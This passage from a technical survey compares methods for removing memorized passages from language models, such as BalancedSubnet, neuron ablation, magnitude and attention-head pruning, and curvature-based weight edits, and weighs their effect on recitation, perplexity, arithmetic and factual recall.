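Here ℓ_other is the model's loss on the other text and ℓ_target is its loss on the target passages. Because of the minus sign, *L* falls when the targets become harder to predict. λ sets the balance between the two losses, and the researchers tried 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The choice between keeping and zeroing a weight is all or nothing, so it has no useful gradient. The algorithm therefore uses a straight-through estimator, which ignores the hard cut-off when computing changes to the scores. After up to 20 passes through the data, the researchers permanently zero the weights that the final mask selects.

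Suppose zeroing one group of weights raises the loss on the targets by 2.0 and the loss on other text by 0.5. With λ at 0.9, *L* changes by 0.45 − 0.20 = +0.25, so the algorithm will tend to keep these weights. If zeroing a second group also raises the target loss by 2.0 but raises the loss on other text by only 0.02, *L* changes by 0.018 − 0.20 = −0.182, and the algorithm will tend to remove that group. Without ℓ_other, the two groups would score the same. With λ at only 0.5, removing either group lowers *L*, so both are likely to be removed. The choice of λ therefore largely determines how much damage the method allows.

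BalancedSubnet removed the noise from the Wikipedia model while raising perplexity only slightly, from 56.87 to 57.18. It was also the only ablation method to remove the backdoors there, but perplexity rose 14%, from 63.15 to 71.86. Fine-tuning on ordinary text also removed the backdoors, with a perplexity of 57.59, but took an hour instead of 15 minutes. Even an algorithm that looks for weights unnecessary for other text may therefore not find enough of them.

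The second loss term protects only the kinds of text that the researcher supplies, so a memorized passage that is neither a target nor in the supplied text gets no particular protection. Many such passages still seem to survive in practice. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, found that BalancedSubnet left far more untargeted recitation in place than their own method, which removes weight directions to which the loss is generally insensitive.

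### Several hundred natural passages in Pythia

For the larger models, Sakarvadia and colleagues used the two collections of 505 naturally memorized passages that Chang and colleagues had published. They applied a stricter test, counting a passage as memorized only if the model, given 32 tokens, produced the next 40 without error. Before any removal, Pythia-2.8B passed this test on 270 passages and Pythia-6.9B on 451. The published results are percentages from the fully trained models, which the table converts to numbers of passages.

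| Method | Unit removed | 2.8B: passages still recited | 2.8B: perplexity | 6.9B: passages still recited | 6.9B: perplexity |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No removal | – | 270 | 21.98 | 451 | 19.46 |
| Slimming | neurons | 161 | 23.22 (+6%) | 293 | 20.14 (+3%) |
| Activations | neurons | 45 | 27.90 (+27%) | 36 | 25.53 (+31%) |
| Hard Concrete | neurons | 44 | 31.75 (+44%) | 69 | 26.98 (+39%) |
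| Greedy | weights | 22 | 32.35 (+47%) | 7 | 34.57 (+78%) |
| Durable | weights | 35 | 35.49 (+61%) | 31 | 33.06 (+70%) |
| Durable-agg | weights | 25 | 48.00 (+118%) | 23 | 38.69 (+99%) |
| Subnet | weights | 50 | 30.08 (+37%) | 16 | 29.41 (+51%) |
| BalancedSubnet | weights | 46 | 23.02 (+5%) | 33 | 22.73 (+17%) |

Greedy removes one weight at a time and recalculates its scores after each removal. Durable removes the weights with the largest gradients on the target passages, ranking them within each layer, and Durable-agg ranks them across the whole model. Subnet learns a mask as BalancedSubnet does, but without the loss term for other text. The researchers left out Zero-Out, Integrated Gradients and one weight-based method because they needed too much time or memory.

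Removing hundreds of passages together did much less damage than the figures for single passages would suggest. When Chang and colleagues used Hard Concrete to remove one passage from Pythia-6.9B, perplexity rose by about 10%. Here it stopped the model from reproducing 382 passages exactly and raised perplexity by 39%. The sets of neurons removed for different passages must overlap a great deal. Sakarvadia and colleagues report that most neuron methods removed 4 to 6% of the neurons across their experiments, far less than the 92% that unrelated sets would require.

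The comparison is rough, though. The two groups report very different starting perplexities for the same model (5.24 and 19.46), although both sampled text from the Pile, so only the percentage changes are worth comparing. An exact-match test also counts a passage as removed if just one token out of 40 is wrong. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, the damage came with much more thorough removal, with more than half of the target's tokens wrong.

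BalancedSubnet was the only method that removed most of the passages without a large rise in perplexity. On Pythia-2.8B it left 46 passages, about as many as Activations (45), but raised perplexity by 5% instead of 27%. On Pythia-6.9B it raised perplexity by 17%, but it also had more passages to remove, and it eliminated 418 there compared with 224 in the smaller model.

### Did it help to remove weights instead of neurons?

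Sakarvadia and colleagues conclude that weight methods remove memorization from Pythia better than neuron methods do. They compared the best runs at four points in the models' training. They attribute the difference to precision, since removing one neuron from Pythia-6.9B removes about 8,000 weights at once.

Precision explains the low number of surviving passages better than it explains the damage. Every weight method in the table except BalancedSubnet raised perplexity more than Activations did. On Pythia-2.8B, Activations left fewer passages than Subnet and did less damage. If precision were the main advantage, Subnet should have had it too.

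Comparing Subnet with BalancedSubnet is more informative, because the main difference is that BalancedSubnet adds a loss term for other text. Adding that term cut the rise in perplexity from 37% to 5% on the smaller model and from 51% to 17% on the larger one, while leaving a similar number of memorized passages. Most of BalancedSubnet's success seems to come from this term, which could also be used when choosing neurons. Sakarvadia and colleagues didn't test a neuron mask with the term, so it is unclear how much their method needs to remove individual weights rather than whole neurons.

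Greedy looks like a counterexample, since it also considers other text but did a lot of damage. A possible reason is how it chooses weights. In the published pseudocode, Greedy calculates the gradient of a loss that combines both kinds of text, then discards the sign and removes the weight with the largest value. A weight may therefore score highly because ordinary text depends on it. The researchers also tried only one setting for Greedy because each run on Pythia-6.9B took about ten hours.

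The number of weights removed is a poor predictor of the damage. BalancedSubnet and Subnet zeroed roughly 2 to 10% of Pythia's weights, while most of the other weight methods zeroed less than 0.01% and did more harm. Removing many weights that the model hardly uses on ordinary text evidently does less damage than removing a few that it needs.

Weight methods may have had another advantage, unrelated to precision, because their algorithms also search the attention blocks, where Eichin and colleagues found most of their effective weights.

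BalancedSubnet's lead is probably somewhat inflated as well, because it had more chances to produce a good result. The researchers tried 72 combinations of settings for it, compared with 18 for Hard Concrete and five for Activations, and chose the best using the same two measures they report. This is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 5% against 27%, but it matters for smaller differences in the table.

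The comparison on Pythia also measured less of the collateral damage than Chang and colleagues' did. It targeted every passage in the collection, so no other memorized passages were left to check for unintended losses. Like their study, it used only perplexity to measure general ability.

### Why planted noise is easier to remove than prose

Activations removed all the planted noise from the small Wikipedia model and raised perplexity by 3.6%, but removing most of the natural passages from Pythia raised it by around 30%. The models are very different, so the type of text may not explain the difference. *Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) compared the two types of text under matched conditions.

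Ghosal and colleagues trained small models on about 16 million tokens of TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. In one version of the data, 100 ordinary stories appeared 128 times each. In the other, the repeated texts were 100 stories with random tokens attached, called canaries. Both versions included 20,000 stories that appeared once. The researchers then located neurons for the repeated texts with Integrated Gradients and with a pruning method, and switched those neurons off.

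Both methods damaged the model more when the target was an ordinary story than when it was a canary. The difference was largest for Integrated Gradients, which was very effective at removing canaries but much less so at removing stories. A plausible explanation is that a model can't predict random tokens from its knowledge of English, so it has to store them separately. It can reproduce a story mostly with knowledge it also uses for other stories, so removing the neurons that carry this knowledge would do more damage.

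This limits what one can learn from TinyMem. The noise is easy to count and the researchers know exactly where they put it, but removing it cleanly is easier than cleanly removing a poem or a news article. It is more like removing a password or a random identification number, which a model's knowledge of ordinary language does little to help it predict. The Pythia results deserve more weight for copyright cases, where the targets are mostly natural prose.

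### Does the damage grow with the number of passages?

The experiments so far used fixed sets of targets. Measuring how damage scales requires varying the number of targets in the same model, as Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) did in *DEPN*, an early study of private data. They fine-tuned BERT, an older model that fills in missing words instead of continuing a text, on emails from the energy company Enron. They then used a version of Integrated Gradients to find the neurons behind memorized phone numbers. To remove several numbers at once, they listed the highest-scoring neurons for each number and zeroed the neurons that appeared on the most lists.

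Their measure of memorization, called exposure, depends on how highly the model ranks the true number among all possible numbers:

$$\text{exposure} = \log_2(\text{number of possibilities}) - \log_2(\text{rank of the true number})$$

If exposure falls by one point, the true number's rank doubles, so an attacker who tries the model's best guesses in order needs about twice as many attempts.

| Phone numbers to erase | Neurons zeroed | Perplexity | Exposure |
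|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 200 | 3.07 → 3.11 (+1%) | 15.74 → 9.78 |
| 100 | 500 | 3.07 → 3.33 (+8%) | 12.46 → 10.47 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 3.07 → 3.81 (+24%) | 8.32 → 8.03 |

Removing more phone numbers at once harmed the model more and protected the numbers less. For 20 numbers, the fall in exposure means an attacker would need roughly 60 times as many guesses. The attacker would need about four times as many for 100 numbers and only about 1.2 times as many for 1,000, even though removing 1,000 did much more harm to the model. Wu and colleagues conclude that their method suits small leaks and performs poorly on large batches.

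The voting probably contributes to this. With 20 phone numbers, a neuron that matters to only a few of them may still get enough votes to be removed. With 1,000, the neurons with the most votes will tend to be those that contribute a little to almost every number, such as neurons that handle digits or the usual phrases before a phone number. These neurons do little to distinguish one number from another, so removing them harms ordinary text without hiding the numbers well.

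The table exaggerates the loss of protection, however, because the larger batches contained numbers that the model had memorized less well. Wu and colleagues set their threshold for memorization at an exposure of 15, and the average for the batch of 1,000 was only 8.32. In a separate comparison, exposure fell by 33% for numbers that appeared at least ten times in the emails and by 23% for rarer ones. Weaker memorization may account for some of the decline, but hardly all of it.

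When Wu and colleagues zeroed 200 randomly chosen neurons as a control, exposure on the phone numbers fell by 3.1 points, more than half of the 5.8-point drop they got with the located neurons, and perplexity didn't change. In Chang and colleagues' test on Pythia, however, random removal had almost no effect on the target. Exposure seems to be sensitive to small disturbances that have little to do with locating a memory, which is another reason DEPN is weak evidence about exactly how fast damage grows in larger language models.

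Shared neurons can also make bulk removal less damaging. Someone who wants to remove all memorized text can disable a mechanism that many passages share, and removing each additional passage then does little or no further damage. In Eichin and colleagues' test on Pythia-1B, zeroing about two in every 100,000 weights was enough. But this works only if nobody needs the other passages. Even then, Eichin and colleagues' largest ablations broke the model. When they included the input embeddings, which turn tokens into vectors, the model lost its ability to predict ordinary text at the same rate as its ability to recite memorized text.

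For very large sets, the best evidence comes from fine-tuning. In *Get Confused Cautiously*, Zhang, Liu and Patras (2024) tried to erase 15,000 memorized passages, each 200 tokens long, from three GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters. Gradient ascent, a standard method that trains the model to give the correct tokens a lower probability, destroyed all three models. The largest one repeated the same words endlessly, and its perplexity fell from 13.83 to 2.07 because such text is easy to predict. Two related methods, which also train on text the model should keep, failed as well.

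Zhang and colleagues' own method makes the model uncertain instead of training it against particular tokens, and it updates only two small parts of the network. The largest model still worked afterward, but it predicted 70% of the memorized tokens correctly under teacher forcing, down from 97%, and its perplexity rose by 38%. Average accuracy on six reasoning tasks fell by only about one percentage point, so testing on those tasks alone would have missed most of the damage.

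Memorized text was also harder to remove from larger models. A rival method that didn't collapse left the 2.7-billion-parameter model with 79.2% of the memorized tokens correct, slightly more than the smallest model got right before any erasure. But Zhang and colleagues used the same 15,000 passages throughout, so their results show that several methods fail at that scale, but not how many passages it takes before they start to fail.

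### Removing passages one after another

Removal requests arrive over months or years, so a developer may have to edit a model that has already been edited. *Forgetting Is Not a Fix* (2026) examined this in three small models, using facts instead of passages. It found that each cut can damage neighbouring knowledge, as expected if the removed fact and its neighbours share parts of the network. More surprisingly, later cuts partly restored facts that earlier cuts had erased.

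In Qwen2-0.5B, an erased fact about the Eiffel Tower partly returned after two further cuts aimed at unrelated concepts. Before any editing, the fact had a loss of 0.05, meaning the model gave the right answer a probability of about 95%. The first cut, which erased the fact, raised the loss to 8.91, and after the two later cuts it was 4.85. The probability of the right answer was still under 1%, but it was almost 60 times higher than just after the first cut. The fact also partly returned in Qwen3-0.6B. The third model gave the right answer a low probability even before editing, so its result adds little.

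Long passages may not behave the same way, since a model must get every token right to recite one. But if ablations interact like this, a test run just after a removal can't guarantee that the passage will stay erased. The developer would have to recheck every earlier passage after each new removal, and also measure the damage to everything else.

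## What is lost when pruning targets no particular passage?

Most of the methods above start from the text of the passages that a developer wants to remove. A developer without specific passages to target can still prune a model so that it recites less memorized text in general. Losing memorized passages is then part of the aim, and the collateral damage is whatever else the model can no longer do.

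### Removing small weights

The simplest approach is magnitude pruning, which zeroes the weights with the smallest absolute values, regardless of what they do. *Pruning as a Defense* (Gupta, Waghela and colleagues, 2025) tested it on five Pythia models. They pruned 10 to 15% of the weights in the smallest model and 35 to 45% in the largest, since small models tolerate less pruning. In some runs they pruned every layer equally, and in others only the attention blocks or only the last quarter of the layers. They then sampled 5,000 training sequences and counted how many the model continued word for word under greedy decoding.

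Each table cell gives the share of sequences recited, then perplexity, both averaged over the two pruning levels used for each model.

| Model | Unpruned | All layers equally | Attention only | Last quarter of layers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pythia-160M | 0.65% / 24.41 | 0.16% / 28.45 | 0.08% / 34.84 | 0.10% / 28.99 |
| Pythia-410M | 1.0% / 14.78 | 0.38% / 19.63 | 0.21% / 23.39 | 0.30% / 19.93 |
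| Pythia-2.8B | 1.5% / 9.32 | 0.69% / 9.92 | 0.30% / 12.93 | 0.50% / 9.99 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1.8% / 8.23 | 1.2% / 8.95 | 0.6% / 10.96 | 0.7% / 9.00 |
| Pythia-12B | 2.2% / 7.42 | 1.6% / 8.06 | 0.8% / 10.79 | 1.0% / 8.33 |

Recitation in the largest model, Pythia-12B, was fairly resistant to pruning. At the lower pruning level, removing 35% of the weights in every layer reduced the share of sequences the model recited from 2.3% to about 1.7% and raised perplexity from 7.42 to 7.98. Pruning only the attention blocks reduced recitation further, to about 0.9%, but raised perplexity by 41%, to 10.44.

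Gupta and colleagues infer from the attention results that these layers store a considerable amount of information. The results are weak evidence, because almost any serious damage to a model reduces the number of exact recitations. A fairer test compares runs with similar perplexity. On Pythia-6.9B, pruning all layers and pruning only the last quarter gave almost the same perplexity (8.95 and 9.00), but the model recited 1.2% of the sequences in one case and 0.7% in the other. The smaller models show the same pattern, so it seems to matter where the weights are removed.

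Pruning the first quarter of Pythia-12B also reduced recitation substantially, to 1.2%, so the memorized text isn't necessarily stored in the late layers. However, perplexity rose more, to 8.79. Recitation probably depends on both the early and late layers, and ordinary text probably depends more on the early ones.

The counts for the small models are unreliable. A share of 0.08% is only four sequences out of 5,000. The same unpruned Pythia-410M also reproduced about 1.5% of the sequences in the runs at one pruning level but 0.5% in the runs at the other. Perplexity was the only measure of damage.

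### Bypassing attention in one layer

Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025), in *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, also found that intervening in late layers did the least collateral damage. They disabled attention in one layer at a time in four Pythia and two GPT-Neo models. They did this by making each position attend only to itself, because zeroing the whole attention output made the models produce gibberish. The attention block still adds a vector similar to its usual output to the residual stream, but it brings in nothing from earlier tokens.

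Bypassing attention in the last quarter of GPT-Neo 1.3B's layers considerably reduced recitation with little change in benchmark scores. Bypassing it in early layers stopped nearly all recitation but reduced benchmark accuracy to the level of guessing. Menta and colleagues explain the difference with a mathematical bound, based on the fact that a change in an early layer passes through all the later ones, each of which can amplify it. The experiments are better evidence than the proof because the bound gives only the largest difference that could arise.

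When late layers were bypassed, scores on PIQA and ARC-Easy, two multiple-choice tests that the researchers class as reasoning, fell less than scores on HellaSwag and LAMBADA, which ask for the right continuation of a text. Bypassing the first layer sometimes left a high score on a benchmark even though the model could no longer write a coherent sentence.

The effect on recitation shrank as the models grew, so bypassing one layer may do little in a much larger model.

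### Removing attention heads that a benchmark doesn't need

An attention block has many heads that work in parallel, and earlier researchers found that models can often do without a large share of them. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, asked whether removing such redundant heads also reduces recitation. They chose the heads without using any memorized passages.

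Their method gives every head a gate that is either open or closed, and leaves the model's weights alone. It adjusts the gates to reduce

$$L = \max(0,\ \ell_{\text{gated}} - \ell_{\text{original}} - \log r) + \lambda \sum_h \sigma(\alpha_h)$$

Here ℓ_gated is the loss with some heads switched off, and σ(α_h) is a number between 0 and 1 for head *h*, whose gate closes when the number is 0.5 or less. The researchers set *r* to 1, so the first term is zero as long as the pruned model predicts the chosen text at least as well as the original model. The second term pushes every gate towards closing. With λ at 0.0001, closing a gate lowers this term by at most 0.0001, so once the loss exceeds the original model's loss, a head tends to be kept if removing it would raise the loss by more than that.

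They ran the procedure separately on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and LAMBADA, a task in which the model must supply the last word of a passage. For each result, they also removed the same number of heads at random and averaged over five random choices. The table shows the number of passages for which the model, given 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly.

| Model | Heads removed | Score before | Score, guided | Score, random | Recited before | Recited, guided | Recited, random |
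|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| *WikiText (perplexity)* | | | | | | | |
| GPT-2-XL | 729 of 1,200 | 10.08 | 9.16 | 146.82 | 5,540 | 473 | 330 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 396 of 1,024 | 7.56 | 7.32 | 18.30 | 20,000 | 2,875 | 4,326 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 374 of 1,024 | 6.90 | 6.73 | 17.20 | 20,000 | 3,500 | 4,751 |
| *LAMBADA (accuracy)* | | | | | | | |
| GPT-2-XL | 558 of 1,200 | 61.3% | 61.5% | 20.1% | 5,540 | 1,133 | 330 |
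| Pythia-2.8B | 249 of 1,024 | 74.9% | 75.4% | 36.2% | 20,000 | 6,995 | 7,326 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 244 of 1,024 | 78.1% | 77.6% | 41.0% | 20,000 | 7,222 | 7,503 |

Random pruning of GPT-2-XL on WikiText raised perplexity from 10.08 to 146.82. The model could hardly predict any text, so it recited fewer passages than after guided pruning (330 compared with 473). (The random counts for GPT-2-XL are the same in both halves of the table even though the numbers of heads differ, so one set is probably a mistake.) In Pythia, too, random removal suppressed recitation nearly as well as guided removal but did far more damage. Recitation fell whichever heads were removed, and guiding the choice mainly limited the damage to the model.

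Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro report WikiText perplexity only for the models pruned on WikiText, and LAMBADA scores only for those pruned on LAMBADA. They tuned and tested the gates on separate texts from the same collection, so the lower perplexity on WikiText may simply mean that the pruned models had specialized in encyclopedia articles. A model with 61% of its heads removed could also have lost many other abilities. The researchers name factual recall and handling long documents as abilities they didn't test.

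Some evidence suggests that guided pruning affects memorized text in particular. The researchers measured the gap between the scores, or logits, that the model gives its two most likely next tokens. On memorized text, the average gap in Pythia-2.8B fell from 8.79 to 3.60, which means the first choice went from about 6,600 times as probable as the second to about 37 times. On other text, the gap barely changed, from 2.01 to 1.86. But the other text was much less predictable to begin with. The model might have lost just as much confidence on an ordinary sentence with an equally obvious next word, and the researchers leave that comparison to future work.

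### Cutting weight directions that little text uses

Merullo and colleagues looked for parts of a model that contribute little to most text but may still support recitation. They removed directions, meaning patterns of change across a whole weight matrix, rather than neurons or single weights. They chose these directions by the curvature of the loss.

Curvature measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move away from their trained values. A step that makes predictions much worse along a high-curvature direction makes little difference along a flat one.

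Calculating this exactly isn't feasible. A matrix of 4,096 by 11,008 weights has about 45 million entries, and a full table of their joint curvature would have about two quadrillion. K-FAC (Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature) gets around this by looking at the inputs and outputs of the matrix separately. Let **a** be the vector entering the matrix at one token and **g** the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output. The gradient for the weights is then the product **g****a**ᵀ. For a direction **u****v**ᵀ, made from one output vector and one input vector of length 1, the estimated curvature is

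$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{g})^2(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{a})^2\big] \approx \mathbb{E}\big[(\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{g})^2\big]\;\mathbb{E}\big[(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{a})^2\big]$$

The approximation averages the two factors separately, as if they were independent. The researchers then need only two much smaller matrices, the averages of **gg**ᵀ and **aa**ᵀ, which they estimated from about 20 million tokens of training text. Each matrix has eigenvectors, which are perpendicular directions, and each eigenvector's eigenvalue is the average squared size of the data along that direction. If **u**_i has eigenvalue λ_i and **v**_j has eigenvalue μ_j, the curvature along **u**_i**v**_jᵀ is approximately λ_iμ_j.

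The edit rewrites the weight matrix as a sum of these directions:

$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\,\mathbf{u}_i\mathbf{v}_j^{\mathsf T}, \qquad C_{ij} = \mathbf{u}_i^{\mathsf T} W \mathbf{v}_j$$

The method ranks all the pairs by λ_iμ_j, keeps the highest-ranked ones until they account for a chosen share of the total curvature, and sets every other C_ij to zero. If four directions had curvatures of 5, 3, 1 and 1, a threshold of 60% would keep the two largest and drop the others.

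In OLMo-2 7B, the researchers applied that 60% threshold to the two matrices that determine the neurons' activations in the MLP blocks of layers 23, 24 and 25. Every neuron keeps its output vector but responds to a narrower range of inputs.

### Why a memorized text looks flat on average

Earlier work linked memorization to high curvature, measured for one example at a time. If a model reproduces a passage exactly, a small change to the weights involved can ruin the prediction, and the loss on that passage rises steeply. Merullo and colleagues looked for memorization in flat directions because they averaged curvature over many texts.

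Suppose one direction has a curvature of 100 for a single memorized text and zero for the other 9,999 texts in a sample. Its average curvature is 0.01. A direction that helps with grammar might have a curvature of 1 for every text, so its average is 1, a hundred times higher. Different memorized texts tend to depend on different directions, so their contributions don't add up as they do in a shared direction.

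The researchers tested this by comparing how strongly memorized text and other text activated different directions. At layer 22, the flattest half of the directions responded about 23% more strongly to memorized text, while the top tenth by curvature responded about 26% more strongly to other text. These differences are consistent with the theory but modest. Ordinary text evidently uses the flat directions too, so removing them is bound to have side effects.

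### How much recitation the edit removed

Merullo and colleagues collected 1,000 training passages that OLMo-2 7B had memorized. They trained BalancedSubnet, the mask method that also protects other text, on half of them. Their own curvature edit finds its directions without these passages, but they used the same half to choose its layers and threshold. They tested both methods on the other half and on historical quotations, none of which they had used for training or tuning.

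| Model | Edit | Held-out training passages recited | Quotations completed | Perplexity |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OLMo-2 7B | None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| | BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |
| | Curvature | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| | Singular values | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |
| OLMo-2 1B | None | 98.5% | 98.5% | 23.19 |
| | BalancedSubnet | 3.0% | 57.0% | 25.41 |
| | Curvature | 2.8% | 27.7% | 26.53 |
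| | Singular values | 3.2% | 39.6% | 26.94 |

The two methods were about equally effective on passages like those BalancedSubnet had learned from, but the curvature edit removed far more of the quotations. It also had lower perplexity on the 7B model, though not on the 1B model.

Part of this success may have little to do with curvature. The last method in the table splits a matrix into components and drops those with the smallest singular values, which change the matrix's output least for inputs of equal size. This standard technique uses no text to rank the components. On the 7B model, it was almost as effective as the curvature edit and left perplexity slightly lower. The curvature edit had a clear advantage on quotations only in the 1B model.

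The quotation test is also easier to pass than the passage test, because it covers only the last eight tokens of each quotation. A general loss of predictive ability could explain some of the failures. In one sample, the edited 7B model still continued the preamble to the US Constitution, but after the first line of the witches' chant in *Macbeth* it repeated the words "toil and trouble".

BalancedSubnet's failures look quite different. For many memorized prompts, the edited model just repeated the word "measure". It sometimes also did this with harmless text. When asked to complete a sentence about the opposite of "up", it gave "down" and then a string of "measure".

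Neither edit fully stopped the model from reciting memorized text when given altered prompts. When the researchers moved the prompt to other positions in a passage, the average length of text the model reproduced exactly rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens with the curvature edit, and from 4.6 to 9.8 with BalancedSubnet.

### Arithmetic and facts suffered most

Merullo and colleagues then tested the edited 7B model on a wide range of tasks, so their study gives the most detailed account of lost abilities among the studies of general pruning. The table gives scores on some of these tests, in percent.

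| Task | Original | BalancedSubnet | Curvature edit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| *Arithmetic* | | | |
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 67.5 | 61.0 | 44.7 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2 | 27.2 | 11.6 |
| University-level mathematics (MMLU-Pro) | 23.4 | 22.6 | 15.8 |
| *Facts from memory (closed-book)* | | | |
| TriviaQA | 78.0 | 76.6 | 64.8 |
| PopQA | 80.7 | 77.9 | 59.8 |
| *Facts from a supplied text (open-book)* | | | |
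| TriviaQA with the relevant article | 76.0 | 70.8 | 72.0 |
| Yes-or-no questions about a text (BoolQ) | 86.3 | 85.3 | 85.4 |
| *Logic and other reasoning* | | | |
| Boolean expressions | 76.4 | 75.6 | 81.2 |
| Logical deduction, three objects | 56.4 | 56.8 | 60.8 |
| Counting objects | 62.4 | 45.6 | 39.6 |
| Plausibility of sports statements | 84.0 | 66.4 | 83.2 |
| Sorting words | 13.6 | 0.4 | 13.6 |

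After the curvature edit, the model kept about two thirds of its original score on school word problems, 74 to 83% on these closed-book questions, and 95% or more on open-book questions. Logical reasoning was mostly preserved, and some scores rose by four or five points. Those gains may be due to chance, since each of these tests seems to have only about 250 questions.

The arithmetic failures could be very specific. In one problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original model and correctly worked out that three cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but then added them up to 220 instead of 260. Scores on the mathematics section of a university-level test fell by 7.5 points, while computer science scores stayed the same.

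Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It hardly changed on questions about common relations, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% of its original value on the names of companies' chief executives. The researchers ordered the relations using an earlier model trained on different data, so the ranking by frequency is approximate.

### Were these skills narrowly used or simply fragile?

Merullo and colleagues suggest that arithmetic and factual recall depend on specialized directions that matter for little other text. A direction that helps add certain numbers has no effect on most sentences, so its average curvature is low and the edit removes it. Open-book questions rely more on finding and copying information, which the model does very often.

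The activation measurements are consistent with this. Tasks that activated the flat directions more strongly tended to lose more performance. Simple sums activated these directions more strongly than ordinary text did, while open-book questions activated them much less than memorized text did.

A simpler explanation is that these skills are fragile, so any damage would affect them first. A sum has only one right answer, while a text can continue acceptably in many ways. Errors also accumulate across steps, so if accuracy per calculation drops from 98% to 90%, a model will solve about 59% of five-step problems instead of 90%. But accumulation can't be the whole explanation, because the model also got worse at single additions and subtractions of two-digit numbers after the edit.

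Other kinds of pruning offer considerable support for the idea that mathematical ability is fragile. In *UniComp*, von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) removed half the weights of LLaMA-3.1-8B with Wanda, a widely used compression method unrelated to memorization. The score on school word problems fell from 76.8 to 19.5, and the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell from 61.4 to 40.6. They also tried quantization, which keeps every weight but stores it less precisely. One four-bit method left the MMLU score unchanged but lowered the score on harder mathematics problems from 30.2 to 19.8. Since quantization doesn't single out rarely used directions, mathematics seems to be unusually sensitive to small errors. However, the score on school word problems fell by only about five points.

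The closest comparison for facts is *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, in which Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) pruned models with up to 33 billion parameters. They measured the largest share of weights they could remove before accuracy fell by more than 5% of its original value. That share was 30 to 40% for closed-book questions (depending on the test), 50 to 60% when the prompt contained the answer, and 70% when the prompt contained a made-up answer that the model had to use instead of the true one. Smaller models trained from scratch showed the same general pattern, with recall of facts declining well before the ability to use information in the prompt.

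That is the same order as after the curvature edit, even though Jin and colleagues weren't trying to cut flat directions. But this doesn't rule out the account based on narrow use, because their pruning methods are designed to preserve each layer's output on a small sample of text, so they too will tend to sacrifice weights rarely needed for that sample. Von Rad and colleagues found that including reasoning problems in the sample improved pruned models' reasoning scores by up to 50%. If those skills were merely fragile, the choice of sample should have mattered much less.

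*When Reasoning Meets Compression* (2025) reports that pruning damages closed-book knowledge more than quantization does. Compression therefore seems to harm factual recall mainly when it removes weights, but it can harm mathematical performance just by storing them less precisely.

BalancedSubnet provides the most direct evidence against fragility as a full explanation. It raised perplexity slightly more than the curvature edit did, but lowered scores on school word problems by only 6.5 points, compared with 22.8. On TriviaQA, the curvature edit lowered the closed-book score more than the open-book score (13.2 points against 4.0), while BalancedSubnet lowered the open-book score more (5.2 against 1.4). If recalling facts were simply more fragile than answering from a supplied text, both edits should have lowered the closed-book score more.

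Equal perplexity doesn't mean an equal disturbance in this comparison, because BalancedSubnet explicitly protects other text and much of its damage may come from prompts that set off the repeated "measure". BalancedSubnet also kept at most about a third of the original score on Relations, another test of facts. The exact figure is unclear because the published table mixes percentages and fractions. The comparison also lacks a control edit that removes randomly chosen directions until perplexity reaches the same level. Merullo and colleagues report no task scores for such an edit, or for the one based on singular values.

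Narrow use probably explains much of the loss of facts. Arithmetic seems to be both narrowly used and fragile, and the existing experiments can't separate the two effects.

### Weak but useful knowledge looks like noise

Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, independently tested the curvature account in networks small enough not to need K-FAC's approximation. They trained an image classifier on ordinary photographs plus 500 images of random noise with random labels, which the network could only memorize. Keeping only the top 45 or so directions in the first layer preserved nearly all the achievable accuracy on photographs, while accuracy on the noise images fell below 30%. In the last layer, no cut-off separated accuracy on the photographs from accuracy on the noise images.

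In a second experiment, the researchers gave 10% of the training photographs wrong labels. They could separate memorized from general knowledge across the whole network when they calculated curvature from only the correctly labelled photographs, but not when the sample included mislabelled ones. A developer editing a language model can't obtain such a clean sample without a full list of what the model has memorized.

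They also worked out in a simple linear model why a cut can remove useful knowledge. The model has *r* informative features and *d* features of pure noise, and it learns from *n* examples. The noise features have a variance of 1, but in a finite sample some combinations of them look stronger than that by chance. An informative feature stands out from them only if its variance exceeds

$$1 + \sqrt{\frac{d}{n-r}}$$

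With 100 noise features and *n* − *r* equal to 400, the threshold is 1.5. A useful feature with a variance of 1.3 falls below it and gets mixed with the noise, so discarding the weakest directions also removes part of that feature. Rare facts in a language model may be lost in a similar way, since each one affects very little of the text used to estimate curvature.

Such a cut is more worthwhile when more of the memorized material is wrong. In the linear model, keeping every direction was best when few labels were wrong, and removing some helped only when many were wrong. In an image classifier trained with 10% random labels, Merullo and colleagues' edit raised accuracy on new images from 67.0% to 71.7%. A language model's rarely used knowledge includes many correct facts, so removing it is more likely to do harm. *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, an explainer from Goodfire,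 the company that developed the edit, says the edit can be heavy-handed.

### How perplexity misses lost skills

OLMo-2 7B had lower perplexity after the curvature edit than after BalancedSubnet, but it was worse at arithmetic. Choosing between the edits by perplexity alone would therefore have been a mistake for anyone who needed arithmetic. The curvature edit did leave the model better at judging sports statements, though perplexity doesn't explain why.

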